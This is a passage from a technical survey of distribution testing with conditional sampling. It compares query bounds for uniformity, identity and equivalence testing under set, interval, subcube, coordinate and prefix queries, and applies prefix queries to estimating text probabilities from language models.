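| 2⁴⁰ | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2⁴² | 4 | 0.47 |
| 2⁴⁴ | 16 | 0.26 |
| 2⁵⁰ | 1,024 | 0.03 |
| 2⁶⁰ | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

The set is useful for only a few sizes around 2⁴². The average of h over all 64 possible sizes is about 0.036, so the query is worth about a thirteenth of what it would be if the tester knew the size and chose its set to match. Kamath proves that the average is at most 20/log N for every set. This bound is loose here, at 0.31, but it falls in proportion to 1/log N, so the values can add up to a constant only after order log N/ε² queries.

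The bound holds even if the tester learns the whole support after making its queries. The tester fails because it chose sets of the wrong size, not because it cannot interpret the answers.

Acharya and colleagues used supports of random size to prove that non-adaptive uniformity testing takes Ω(log N) queries. This confirmed a conjecture of Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, who had proved a lower bound of order log log N. Acharya and colleagues also proved that non-adaptive algorithms need Ω(log N) queries to estimate the size of the support to within a constant factor, which an adaptive algorithm can do with only about log log N queries.

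The table below compares the three types of access. Where a cell gives two bounds, the first is a number of queries known to be enough, and the second is a number known to be necessary.

| Access | Uniformity | Identity | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draws | Θ(√N/ε²) | Θ(√N/ε²) | Θ(max(N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √N/ε²)) |
| Conditional, non-adaptive | Õ(log N/ε²); Ω(log N + 1/ε²) | Õ(log N/ε²); Ω(log N + 1/ε²) | Õ(log N/ε²); Ω(log N/ε²) |
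| Conditional, adaptive | Õ(1/ε²); Ω(1/ε²) | Õ(1/ε²); Ω(1/ε²) | Õ(log log N/ε + 1/ε⁵); log log N + 1/ε², up to smaller factors |

For non-adaptive testers, the number of queries depends on N in the same way for uniformity, identity and equivalence testing, up to smaller factors. Kamath calls this somewhat surprising, because equivalence is clearly harder than identity under the other two types of access. The dependence on ε remains open for non-adaptive uniformity and identity testing. In Kamath's construction, the tester has to find the right scale and also detect a small difference there, so log N and 1/ε² multiply. The same construction doesn't yield a product for uniformity testing, because a distribution that is uniform on a small random support is far from uniform on the whole domain and can be recognised without detecting a small difference.

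With N = 2⁶⁴ and ε = 0.1, identity testing takes about 4 × 10¹¹ ordinary draws, 6,400 non-adaptive queries or 100 adaptive ones, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For equivalence testing, the non-adaptive bound is also 6,400, but the adaptive bound is about 100,000 because of its 1/ε⁵ term. An adaptive tester can always use the non-adaptive method instead by ignoring its earlier answers. For equivalence testing, the adaptive bound is smaller only when log N exceeds about 1/ε³, which means strings of more than 1,000 bits for ε = 0.1 and a million bits for ε = 0.01.

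Kamath's algorithm therefore also improves the known query bound for adaptive equivalence testing on domains of ordinary size. For N = 10¹² and ε = 0.01, the adaptive bound is about 10¹⁰ queries, while Kamath's non-adaptive bound is about 400,000 before logarithmic factors. Those factors raise it roughly a thousandfold, to about 4 × 10⁸, still well below 10¹⁰.

### One round of adaptivity

A tester can also be partly adaptive, submitting its queries in batches and choosing each batch after seeing the answers to the earlier ones. Canonne and Gur formally defined such testers in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (2017). A non-adaptive tester has zero rounds of adaptivity, and a tester with one round submits two batches.

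One round of adaptivity is enough for the identity tester of Falahatgar and colleagues, which makes Õ(1/ε²) queries, because most of its steps choose their sets using only the known distribution D*. The exception is the step that looks for elements or groups with too much probability under D. If the excess is concentrated in a few places, only draws from D will reliably find them. The tester makes those draws in its first batch of queries and compares the results with other elements in the second. In the example of the hidden support, a single draw in the first batch supplies the element x that the non-adaptive tester couldn't identify.

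Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalence Testing*, designed a one-round tester for two unknown distributions, D₁ and D₂. Before making any queries, it builds one random set at each of the densities 1, 1/2, 1/4, …, 1/N. In the first batch, it draws about 20/ε elements from D₁, and also some from each random set under both distributions. In the second batch, it queries each set S together with each drawn element x, and compares how often x appears under D₁ and D₂. Whatever the probability of x, one of the sets probably has a weight similar to it.

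A random set has the same average weight under D₁ and D₂, but a particular set may not, and the imbalance could hide a difference in x. The tester therefore makes a further check in the second batch. It compares x, by pair queries, with the elements that it drew from S, and estimates what share of the draws are not noticeably heavier than x. It rejects if this share differs between D₁ and D₂. The total is

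O(log N · log log N · log(1/ε)/ε⁹).

At the time, the best nonadaptive tester took log¹²N/ε² queries, so fixing all queries in advance seemed to matter a great deal. Kamath's nonadaptive tester now uses about log N/ε² queries.

The binary search for equivalence takes about log log N rounds, and it is unknown how few rounds are enough to test with log log N queries. Trying several densities per round shortens the search but takes more guesses. With 64 possible scales, eight evenly spaced guesses narrow the range to about eight scales, and eight more in the next round finish the search. This takes 16 guesses in two rounds, while binary search takes six guesses in six rounds. With a fixed number of rounds, this kind of search takes a power of log N guesses, so reaching log log N in a constant number of rounds would need a different idea.

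## Testing with only intervals, subcubes or single coordinates

Many of the best testers condition on large random sets, such as 17 million elements scattered over a domain of size 2⁶⁴. Few real systems could answer such a query. Adar, Fischer and Levi (2024), in *Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries*, argue that anyone who can restrict a distribution to an arbitrary subset probably has a full description of it, and so doesn't need to sample.

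Realistic conditions follow the structure of the domain. If the outcomes have an order, as dates do, the natural condition is an interval. If each outcome is a list of attributes, as in a database, users already select records by fixing some attributes, which is a subcube query. *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples* adds an example from cryptography, where an attacker tampers with a device to fix some internal bits and then studies the output. A coordinate query is a subcube query that fixes every coordinate except one and redraws that one.

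### Intervals and the hidden block length

With pair queries a tester can compare any two elements, but with two-element intervals it can compare only neighbours. Canonne and colleagues use this limitation to prove that testing uniformity with intervals takes Ω(log N/log log N) queries, even when the alternative is at distance 1/3 from uniform.

Their adversary cuts the domain into blocks of equal length. In each block, a coin toss decides which half gets probability (1 + 2ε)/N per element and which gets (1 − 2ε)/N, so every block has the same total probability as under the uniform distribution. The adversary chooses the block length at random and shifts all the blocks by a random amount. With N = 2¹⁰⁰, the length can be any power of two from about 2³³ to 2⁶⁷.

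An interval much shorter than a block almost always falls within one half of it, where all elements are equally likely. An interval much longer than a block consists mostly of whole blocks, which all have the correct weight. Samples from it rarely fall in the same block twice, and a single sample from a block gives no information, because either half was equally likely to be the favoured one. A query is therefore useful only if its length is within a factor of roughly log²N of the block length. Each query can be useful for only on the order of log log N of the roughly ⅓ log N possible block lengths, so the tester needs on the order of log N/log log N queries to come close enough to the actual one. This bound is asymptotic and weak for realistic domains, since even at N = 2¹⁰⁰ a single query could be useful for about 20 of the 34 possible lengths.

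Pair queries detect the same distributions easily, because two elements picked at random have different probabilities half the time.

Canonne and colleagues' original interval tester draws 20/ε elements from D and estimates each one's probability by repeated halving, which needs only interval queries. It rejects if the two halves at any level have noticeably different weights, or if the final estimate is too far from 1/N. Each comparison must be accurate to about ε/log N, which takes about log²N/ε² queries. With log N levels for each of the O(1/ε) elements, the total is Õ(log³N/ε³), or about 10⁹ queries for N = 2¹⁰⁰ and ε = 0.1.

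Adar and colleagues lowered this to Õ(log N/ε²), about 10,000 queries for the same values. Their tester also works for two unknown distributions. It treats each number as a string of bits and developed out of subcube testing.

### Splitting the distance across coordinates

Suppose D returns either 100 zeros or 100 ones, each with probability 1/2. Each bit on its own is a fair coin flip, yet D is almost as far from uniform as possible. Looking at the bits separately doesn't reveal their dependence, but conditioning on the first bit does, because it determines all the others.

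Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty's chain rule, in *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples*, shows that conditioning always reveals a difference of this kind:

d(D, D*) ≤ Σᵢ E_w[d(Dᵢ|w, D*ᵢ|w)]

Here w is the first i − 1 bits of a draw from D, E_w is the average over such draws, and Dᵢ|w is the distribution of bit i among strings that begin with w. If D is ε-far from D*, the n terms add up to at least ε, so they average at least ε/n. The tester picks a position i at random, draws a string from D, and conditions on its first i − 1 bits. It then checks whether bit i has the probability it would have under D*.

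A tester that tries about n/ε positions and makes n²/ε² queries at each uses about n³/ε³ queries in total, which is the bound in their paper up to logarithmic factors. For binary strings, trying each size of discrepancy in turn, as the refined uniformity tester does, reduces this to Õ(n²/ε²), the bound that later papers quote.

This method still makes too many queries, because the sum of the distances can be much larger than the distance from uniform. Suppose the bits are independent and each is 1 with probability 1/2 + δ. The sum in the chain rule is nδ, but the distance from uniform is only about δ√n, because the number of ones fluctuates by about √n/2 even under the uniform distribution. To be at distance ε, the bits need a bias of about ε/√n. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.01, but the tester above is designed to detect a bias of 0.001, so it makes about 100 times too many queries.

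Adar and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of each bit using the relative measure from the adaptive equivalence tester of Falahatgar and colleagues, for which a discrepancy of x takes about 1/x queries to detect. They prove that these discrepancies, averaged over w and added up over the coordinates, come to at least

d²/(24 log(2n/d)),

where d is the total variation distance. The proof goes through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of difference that adds up exactly over coordinates, as total variation distance does not. KL divergence can be enormous when a bit is nearly certain under one distribution. To avoid this, the proof first adjusts such bits slightly, which removes at most half of the distance.

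A random position therefore has an average discrepancy of about ε²/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, and Õ(n/ε²) queries are enough to detect it. The tester needs no description of either distribution. For strings over larger alphabets, n becomes the number of bits needed to write down an outcome.

The same method tests whether the coordinates of D are independent. The tester compares D with the distribution in which each coordinate is distributed as in D but the coordinates are independent. It can simulate a conditional query for bit i of this second distribution by taking bit i of a fresh draw from D. This also takes Õ(n/ε²) queries for binary strings, while the lower bound is Ω(√n/ε²). Adar and colleagues leave open whether either problem can be solved with fewer than about n queries.

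The bound for intervals follows because each of these conditions fixes the beginning of a string, and the strings with a given beginning form an interval when read as binary numbers. The interval tester needs one round of adaptivity because it must draw strings before it can condition on their beginnings.

### Random restrictions and the mean

Testing uniformity takes fewer subcube queries than testing equivalence. The reason is clearest for product distributions, whose coordinates are independent. With each bit written as +1 or −1, the mean vector lists the average value of each coordinate, and every entry is zero under the uniform distribution. If a product distribution is ε-far from uniform, its mean vector has Euclidean length at least of order ε.

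To estimate this length, a tester can take two draws, multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. The expected sum is the squared length of the mean vector, and the noise in one sum is about √n. With m draws there are about m²/2 pairs, so averaging over them reduces the noise to about √n/m. The tester can therefore detect a squared length of ε² once m is of order √n/ε².

Subcube testers need Ω(√n/ε²) queries in general, because they need that many even for product distributions. The coordinates of a product distribution are independent, so fixing some of them gives no information about the others, and subcube queries are no more useful than ordinary samples.

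When coordinates are dependent, a distribution can differ from uniform and still pass a test of the mean. The example of all zeros or all ones has the same mean vector as the uniform distribution. *Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning* (Canonne, Chen and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem with a procedure called a random restriction.

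1. Choose a random set of coordinates to leave free, including each with probability σ.
2. Draw a string x from D.
3. Condition on every other coordinate having the value it has in x.

In the example, fixing one coordinate determines all the free ones. Every entry of the mean vector is then +1 or −1, so with 25 free coordinates its length is 5.

For any D, Canonne, Chen and colleagues prove that the average length of the mean vector after a random restriction is at least

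σ · (average distance from uniform of the fixed coordinates),

up to logarithmic factors and a tiny error term. They also prove that the distance of D from uniform is at most the average distance of the fixed coordinates plus the average distance of the free ones after conditioning. If D is ε-far from uniform, at least one of these two averages must therefore be large. If the fixed coordinates are far from uniform, the restricted mean is long and a test of the mean detects it. Otherwise the free coordinates are far from uniform after conditioning, and the tester repeats the procedure on them. There are far fewer of them, so the process ends quickly. The total is Õ(√n/ε²).

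The strings can be seen as the corners of an n-dimensional cube, whose edges join strings that differ in one bit. If D isn't uniform, its probabilities must change along some edges, and at those edges the differing bit is biased once all the others are fixed. This helps explain why a restriction produces a nonzero mean. The proof quantifies this with a strengthened form of Pisier's inequality, which bounds how far a function is from constant by how much it changes along edges.

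The inequality also gives a simpler tester that uses Õ(n/ε²) queries. It draws a string, frees one coordinate and checks whether that bit is fair. A tester that leaves many coordinates free examines many edges with each query, which reduces the n in this bound to √n.

The table compares the bounds for uniformity testing on strings of 100 bits with ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

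| Access | Bound | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draws | √N/ε² | 10¹⁷ |
| Intervals | log N/ε² | 10,000 |
| Single coordinates and ordinary draws | n/ε² | 10,000 |
| Subcubes | √n/ε² | 1,000 |
| Pairs or arbitrary sets | 1/ε² | 100 |

All the restricted queries remove the exponential dependence on n. The differences among them are less certain at n = 100, where two factors of log n come to about 44, more than the tenfold difference between the rows for intervals and subcubes.

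Knowing something about D can help an ordinary tester much more than a subcube tester. A distribution is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 never lowers a string's probability. *Testing Unate Distributions* (Lee, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound of about n/ε² ordinary draws for testing uniformity when D is known to be monotone, compared with 2^(n/2)/ε² for an arbitrary D. A subcube tester still needs about √n queries, up to logarithmic factors, even when D is known to be monotone.

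### Redrawing one coordinate

Queries that leave a single coordinate free are enough to test uniformity, but they can fail in identity testing. Suppose D* tosses a fair coin and then generates 100 independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails, while the unknown D always uses 0.1. The distance between the two distributions is almost exactly 1/2. A typical draw from D has about ten ones, and D* would almost never produce such a string after tails. If a tester redraws one bit of that string, the new bit is 1 with probability 0.1 under D, and the probability under D* differs by only about 10⁻⁷⁵. Coordinate queries near typical draws from D therefore can't detect the difference.

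Blanca, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling*, rule out such cases by assuming that D* satisfies approximate tensorization of entropy. For identity testing, this property implies that for some constant c and every D,

KL(D, D*) ≤ c · Σᵢ E_x[KL(Dᵢ|x, D*ᵢ|x)],

where x is a draw from D and Dᵢ|x is the distribution of coordinate i when all the others are fixed as in x. Any large overall difference must therefore appear in the single coordinates. Product distributions satisfy the condition with c = 1, and researchers have proved it for many models of interacting particles at high temperature. The assumption concerns only D*, which the tester knows in full, and D can be arbitrary.

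When c is constant and D* gives no conditional outcome an extremely small probability, Õ(n/ε) queries are enough, and Blanca and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Here ε is a KL divergence, so detecting a total variation distance of ε means detecting a KL divergence of order ε², which takes about n/ε² queries, as in uniformity testing.

Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy*, extend the method to the case where D* is a mixture of k components that each satisfy the condition, as in the example above. The difference between D and D* then splits into differences within components, which coordinate queries detect, and differences in how often each component occurs. To detect the second kind, the tester makes ordinary draws, randomly assigns each to a component using the components' probabilities under D* given that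 draw, and compares the frequencies with the known weights. This adds about √k/ε draws, up to a logarithmic factor. In the example, a few draws are enough, because about half the strings from D* have a majority of ones, and D almost never produces such a string.

Gay and colleagues also describe how an experimenter might make coordinate queries. In Glauber dynamics, a common model of particle systems, each step redraws the state of one random particle given all the others. An experimenter who can set up the system in a chosen configuration and run one step gets a coordinate sample. To get a sample for a particular particle, they repeat this and discard the steps that updated a different one. This assumes they can see which particle was updated, even if its state stays the same.

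Some properties also show up in single coordinates without any assumption like Blanca's. One is unateness, a looser form of monotonicity in which, for each coordinate, raising the bit either never lowers the probability or never increases it. Lee and colleagues show that if D is far from unate, there is a coordinate where raising the bit increases the probability at some strings and lowers it at others. Their tester looks for such a coordinate with Õ(n^(3/2)/ε²) queries. Testing monotonicity takes about n subcube queries. Testing either property with ordinary draws takes exponentially many draws.

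### Interval queries on real samplers

Many standard programs for generating random numbers make interval queries easy. An inverse transform sampler, for example, picks a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns the value at which the target's cumulative probability reaches u. Restricting u to the matching range conditions the output on an interval, so each query takes a single run. Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning*, used this idea in a tester called Lachesis, which requires access to the program's source code. For binomial and Poisson distributions, the program draws from a simpler distribution and rejects some of the results to correct the proportions. Lachesis restricts u when the program draws from the simpler distribution and leaves the rejection step unchanged.

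Lachesis estimates the probability of an element x by shrinking an interval around it. Starting with the whole domain, it repeatedly draws an element from the interval and shrinks the interval so that the draw lies on its edge, until only x is left. Each step multiplies the remaining probability by a random factor spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the number of steps averages ln(1/D(x)), or about seven for an element of probability 1/1000. Averaging the number of steps over many runs therefore gives an estimate of D(x).

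This calculation is exact only for continuous distributions, so Lachesis spreads the probability of each integer over a small triangle around it. It simulates draws from the resulting distribution by rejection sampling, which takes few queries when neighbouring integers have similar probabilities. For a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the expected number of queries grows only as log²λ, up to smaller factors, although the domain is infinite. Lachesis then uses the estimates for a sample of draws from D to calculate the distance from the target.

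Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared Lachesis with CubeProbe, an earlier tester that uses subcube queries, on binomial samplers and reported that Lachesis was about 1,000 times faster. They also altered constants in the code of several samplers to check whether Lachesis would detect the changes. For a binomial distribution with 31,306 trials and success probability 0.16, it accepted the correct program after 46,000 queries. It rejected one faulty version after 38,000 queries and the other four after nearly 10 million each. For a Poisson distribution with mean 100,000, it accepted the correct program and two harmless variants after about a million queries each, and rejected three faulty versions after between 1.1 and 7.7 million.

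In these experiments, Lachesis had to accept samplers within about 0.01 of the target and reject those at distance 0.5 or more. Rejection is therefore guaranteed only for very bad samplers, although a tester may also catch milder errors. Ordinary draws would have been competitive. The binomial distribution above has more than 99% of its probability on about 400 values, and learning a distribution over 400 values to within 0.1 takes on the order of 40,000 draws. For the Poisson distribution, about 1,900 values are enough, which means roughly 190,000 draws instead of a million queries. Lachesis is a large improvement over CubeProbe, another conditional tester, but it would have an advantage over ordinary sampling only on distributions spread over many more values.

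Earlier testers such as Barbarik, which uses pair queries, tested samplers of solutions to large logical formulas, where ordinary sampling is infeasible. CubeProbe, published in 2024, tests samplers that can still run with some of the variables fixed, so it can make subcube queries directly. It uses about log²N queries at fixed accuracy, and the same number with interval queries when the target is uniform. Lachesis replaces N in this count with the size of the support when the target is uniform, so it makes fewer queries if the sampler returns only a small part of the domain.

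## Prefix queries and the probability of a string

The interval tester that makes Õ(log N/ε²) queries conditions only on prefixes of strings. An algorithm can use the same queries to estimate the probability of any given string, and with enough of these estimates it can measure how far apart two distributions over strings are.

The prefix sets form a tree. The root is the empty prefix, whose set contains every string. Each incomplete prefix w branches into w0 and w1, which divide its set between them, and the leaves are the complete strings. Let D(1|w) be the probability that a string beginning with w continues with 1, and let D(0|w) = 1 − D(1|w). The 2ⁿ − 1 values of D(1|w), one for each incomplete prefix, describe D completely. A prefix query on w returns the leaf reached by starting at w and choosing each branch with its probability under D.

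Adar and colleagues describe prefix queries as those a database can answer quickly when it keeps its records sorted by their attributes in a fixed order. In a phone book, for example, it is easy to find everyone with the surname Smith, or everyone named John Smith, but finding everyone with the first name John means reading the whole book.

### Multiplying along a path

The probability of a string x is the product of the branch probabilities on the path from the root to x:

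D(x) = D(x₁) · D(x₂|x₁) · … · D(xₙ|x₁…xₙ₋₁)

Let x = 1011, and suppose that half of all draws from D begin with 1. Of the draws that begin with 1, 40% continue with 0. Of those that begin with 10, half continue with 1, and of those that begin with 101, 80% end in 1. Then D(x), the probability of drawing x, is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08. An algorithm can estimate each factor by conditioning on the prefix and counting how often the next bit matches x. A 100-bit string may have probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and never appear in an ordinary sample, yet all 100 of its factors may be near 1/2 and easy to estimate.

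The errors in the factors also multiply. If each of 100 estimates were 1% too high, their product would be too high by a factor of 2.7. But the estimates come from separate queries, so their errors are independent, and the high estimates mostly offset the low ones. If the typical error in each estimate is 1%, the typical error in the product is about 10%, which is 1% multiplied by √100.

To estimate D(x) to a relative accuracy of ε, the algorithm therefore needs each factor only to a relative accuracy of about ε/√n. A factor near 1/2 takes about n/ε² queries, and there are n factors, so the total is about n²/ε². For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about a million queries.

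### Unlikely branches

The calculation fails if the path to x includes a very unlikely branch. Measuring a factor of 0.001 to a given relative accuracy takes about 1,000 times as many queries as measuring a factor of 1/2. If the next bit of x never appears in the samples, the algorithm estimates D(x) as zero.

Kumar, Meel and Pote (2023), in *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning*, estimate the probability of each bit of the string given the bits before it. At each position, their algorithm makes queries until the string's bit has appeared k = 4n/ε² times, and its estimate is k divided by the number of queries. This keeps the relative error below about 1/√k however small the probability is, but estimating a probability of p takes k/p queries on average.

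For strings drawn from D itself, the branches that take many queries to measure do not raise the average number of queries much. A branch of probability p takes k/p queries, but a draw from D follows it only with probability p. Each of the two branches at a position therefore adds k queries to the average, for a total of 2k per position and 8n²/ε² per string.

This balance disappears when an algorithm compares two distributions, because it draws a string from D₁ and estimates its probability under D₂. A branch that is common under D₁ may have a probability of one in a billion under D₂. Kumar and colleagues address this by "taming" D₂. Whenever the algorithm needs a next bit from D₂, it tosses a fair coin with probability 2θ and queries D₂ otherwise. Every branch then has probability at least θ, and the tamed distribution is within total variation distance θn of D₂. With n = 100 and θ = 0.0005,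 the distance is at most 0.05, and the right bit appears at least once in 2,000 queries on average.

Taming limits the number of queries, but the limit is high. With θ of order ε/n, the analysis allows about n³/ε³ queries for a single string. Adar describes a version that rounds extreme branch probabilities to 0 or 1, and gives its query count as Õ(n³/ε²).

### Simulating a nearby distribution

Adar reduced this to O(n²/ε²) by requiring only that the estimates together describe a distribution close to D, even if the estimates for some strings are inaccurate.

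Imagine an algorithm that visits all 2ⁿ − 1 incomplete prefixes and estimates the next-bit probability at each one from m queries. The estimates define a distribution D̃ over strings. Adar measures how far D̃ is from D by the KL divergence,

KL(D̃, D) = Σₓ D̃(x) ln(D̃(x)/D(x)),

which is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is the average, over strings drawn from D̃, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

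KL divergence suits this problem because, unlike total variation distance, it decomposes exactly along the tree. KL(D̃, D) is the sum, over the n positions, of the divergence between the two distributions of the next bit, averaged over prefixes drawn from D̃.

It also handles unlikely branches well. If the true probability of a bit is p and the estimate is q, the divergence between the two is at most

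(q − p)²/(p(1 − p)).

With m queries, the expected value of (q − p)² is p(1 − p)/m, so the p's cancel and the expected divergence is at most 1/m for every branch, however unlikely. Summed over n positions, the expected divergence for the whole string is at most n/m, which is ε² when m = n/ε². By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so D̃ is within about ε of D.

If the same argument used total variation distance, the error at each position would be of order 1/√m and the errors would add up to n/√m, so m would have to be about n²/ε². For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is a million queries at each prefix instead of 10,000.

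Suppose a branch has probability 0.0001 and the algorithm makes 10,000 queries at its prefix. There is a 37% chance that the branch never appears, and D̃ then gives probability zero to every string beyond it. Those estimates are completely wrong, but they add only about 0.0001 to KL(D̃, D) at that position, because the missing strings had little weight. KL(D, D̃), by contrast, would be infinite, since D sometimes produces strings that D̃ never does.

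No algorithm could visit all the prefixes of 100-bit strings, so Adar's algorithm estimates the number at a prefix only when a request first reaches it, then stores the estimate. The order of the estimates has no effect on D̃ because estimates at different prefixes are independent. The algorithm handles two kinds of request. Given a string, it multiplies the numbers along the path and returns the string's probability under D̃. To draw a sample, it walks down from the root, tossing a coin with the stored or newly estimated probability at each prefix, and returns the string it reaches and that string's probability. Either request takes O(n²/ε²) prefix queries. After a thousand requests for 100-bit strings, the algorithm has stored at most 100,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 numbers.

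Storing the estimates keeps the answers consistent. Two strings that share their first 60 bits reuse the same 60 estimates, and the probabilities of 0 and 1 after any prefix always add up to 1, so every answer could have come from one distribution fixed at the start. If each string's probability were estimated separately, the estimates might add up to 1.2 over the whole domain. An algorithm that expects exact probabilities can run on D̃ without modification, and its result is off only by as much as D̃ differs from D. However, the value for any particular string is not guaranteed to be accurate.

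The method needs only a tree of permitted query sets in which each set splits into two others. Interval queries have such a tree, because an interval can be cut in half, and so do subcube queries. Pair queries do not, because no pair is half of the whole domain.

### Why the bound is n²/ε²

Adar also proves that any algorithm needs on the order of n²/ε² prefix queries to estimate the probability of a string within a factor of 1 ± ε, even if it is allowed to fail on a small fixed share of the distribution.

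In the proof, an adversary tosses a fair coin at every prefix to decide which next bit to favour. The favoured bit gets probability (1 + δ)/2 and the other gets (1 − δ)/2, where δ = √2·ε/√n. The distribution is always within ε of uniform. The probability of a string x depends only on how many of its n bits are the favoured ones. Raising this count by √n multiplies the probability by about 1 + 2.8ε, so an estimate within a factor of 1 ± ε has to get the count right to within the order of √n.

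Finding out which bit the adversary favoured at one prefix takes about 1/δ² queries, or n/(2ε²). An algorithm that checks only some of the positions and extrapolates must still check a constant fraction of them to get the count right to within √n. It therefore needs about n/ε² queries at each of about n positions, or about n²/ε² in total. Adar's proof also covers algorithms that make only a few queries at each position or choose positions based on earlier answers.

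Each prefix query returns all the remaining bits, but on average only about the first two help to estimate D(x). After a prefix of x, each new bit matches x only about half the time, and once a bit differs from x, the later bits depend on coins that have no effect on D(x).

The proof requires strings of at least 4.5 × 10¹⁶ bits, so it shows how the number of queries grows but gives little information about strings of ordinary length. The number grows much faster than it does with queries on arbitrary sets, where a typical element takes only about log log N = log n queries at fixed accuracy. Adar and colleagues point out that methods that descend a tree can't get down to this number, because those methods also work with restricted queries, for which the related testing problems take a power of log N queries.

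### The distance between two string models

As Kumar and colleagues argue, most applications only need two samplers to be close, so it is often more useful to know the distance between them than whether they are identical.

As with arbitrary sets, the estimate is the average of max(0, 1 − D₂(x)/D₁(x)) over O(1/ε²) strings x drawn from D₁. Adar's algorithm simulates both distributions, draws the strings from D̃₁, the simulation of D₁, and looks up each string's probability in both simulations. This takes O(n²/ε²) queries per string and O(n²/ε⁴) in total. If the two simulations and the averaging each contribute an error of at most ε/3, the result is within ε of the true distance.

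Taming is unnecessary. If D₁ often follows a branch that D₂ almost never follows, D̃₂ may give that branch probability zero, but this changes the term in the average only slightly, for example from 0.9999 to 1.

The table gives the bounds for n = 100 and ε = 0.1, without constants and logarithmic factors in the query bounds.

| Access | Bound | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draws | N/log N | 10²⁸ |
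| Prefix queries, Kumar and colleagues | n³/ε⁵ | 10¹¹ |
| Prefix queries, Adar | n²/ε⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Exact next-bit probabilities | n/ε² | 10⁴ |

In the published version of *Distance Estimation for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions*, Meel, Kumar and Pote describe their distance estimator as the first for conditional sampling to use a polynomial number of queries. Testing whether two distributions are exactly equal takes only Õ(n/ε²) prefix queries, or about 10,000 for the values in the table. It isn't known whether estimating the distance has to take so many more. The best lower bound that Kumar and colleagues cite, which holds even for distributions with independent bits, is of order n/log n, while the upper bound grows as n².

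### Prefixes as intervals

Every prefix set is an interval when the strings are read as binary numbers, but few intervals are prefix sets. Four-bit numbers have 136 intervals and only 31 prefix sets, counting each complete string as a prefix. For example, the interval from 7 to 8 is not a prefix set, because 0111 and 1000 differ in the first bit.

Lower bounds for intervals therefore apply to prefix queries too. Canonne and colleagues' lower bound for testing uniformity, Ω(log N/log log N), becomes Ω(n/log n) for n-bit strings. The hidden block length in their proof corresponds to a hidden level of the tree. The next bit after each prefix at that level is biased in a random direction, and all other next bits are fair. To detect the bias, an algorithm needs several of its samples to pass through the same prefix at that level, which is unlikely unless its queries start close to it.

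Unlike pair queries, prefix queries thus can't test uniformity with a constant number of queries, even at a fixed ε. Prefix sets are subcubes, so the subcube lower bound of √n/ε² also applies. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that bound is 1,000 queries and the best known tester uses 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

### Tokens instead of bits

A language model's texts vary in length, so the product of the next-token probabilities is only the probability that a text begins with those tokens. To get the probability of the complete text, *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) also multiplies by the probability that a special end-of-sequence symbol comes next, which gives T + 1 factors for a text of T tokens.

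A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens fits into 16 bits per token, so a text of 100 tokens can be written as a string of 1,600 bits. The binary algorithm can't run on this string, because it has to condition on the first few bits of a token and a user can supply only whole tokens. If it could, the bound n²/ε² would suggest about 3 × 10⁸ queries per text for ε = 0.1.

At a boundary, each query yields one complete next token, and the algorithm has to estimate the probabilities of all V tokens in the vocabulary from these draws. The same calculation as for bits gives an expected divergence of up to (V − 1)/m from m queries, instead of 1/m. The algorithm then needs about VT/ε² queries at each of T positions. For V = 50,000, T = 100 and ε = 0.1, the total is 5 × 10¹⁰ queries per text, ignoring constants, which is nearly 200 times the binary figure. Kumar and colleagues also find that the number of queries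 grows in proportion to the alphabet size.

Rare tokens cause most of this increase. With Kumar and colleagues' method, the number of queries for a text is about 4T/ε² multiplied by the sum of 1/p over its tokens, where p is each token's probability. If every token in a 100-token text had probability at least 0.1, this would be at most 4 × 10⁷. The average over all texts is thousands of times higher because the occasional very unlikely token takes a very large number of queries to measure.

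If the user could restrict the next token to a chosen set, the algorithm could repeatedly split the vocabulary in half, as it does with bits, and the number of queries would grow only with log V. With this access, Adar and colleagues test whether two distributions are equal using Õ(T log V/ε²) queries, or about 160,000 for the same values.

A prefix written in characters may not correspond to a single prefix set over tokens. Texts that begin with the letters "th", for example, may start with the token "the", with "this", or with "t" followed by "he". *Transducing Language Models* (2026) uses the fact that such a collection of texts divides uniquely into separate prefix sets, here one for each shortest token sequence that spells out "th" or more. To sample from the whole collection, an algorithm has to choose among these sets in proportion to their probabilities, so it first needs to know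 or estimate those probabilities.

### When the probabilities are visible

The algorithm has had to estimate probabilities so far because it sees only samples. A language model computes the probability of every possible next token before it picks one. If the interface returns these probabilities, the algorithm can look up each factor in the chain rule. Finding the probability of a text then takes one lookup per token and one for the end-of-sequence symbol, with no sampling error. A 100-token text takes 101 lookups instead of billions of queries, and this number doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary or how likely each token is.

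Comparing two models still requires averaging over about 1/ε² texts, because looking up exact probabilities doesn't reduce the variation from one text to another. At ε = 0.1, this means drawing about 100 texts from the first model and making about 100 lookups per text in each model, or roughly 20,000 lookups in total.

Testing for exact equality takes even fewer. If the models are at distance ε or more, the texts that the first model makes more probable than the second have total probability at least ε under the first. When ε = 0.1, thirty texts drawn from the first model will include one of these about 96% of the time, and looking up its probability under both models reveals the difference, however small. With samples alone, the algorithm would have to detect that difference despite sampling noise.

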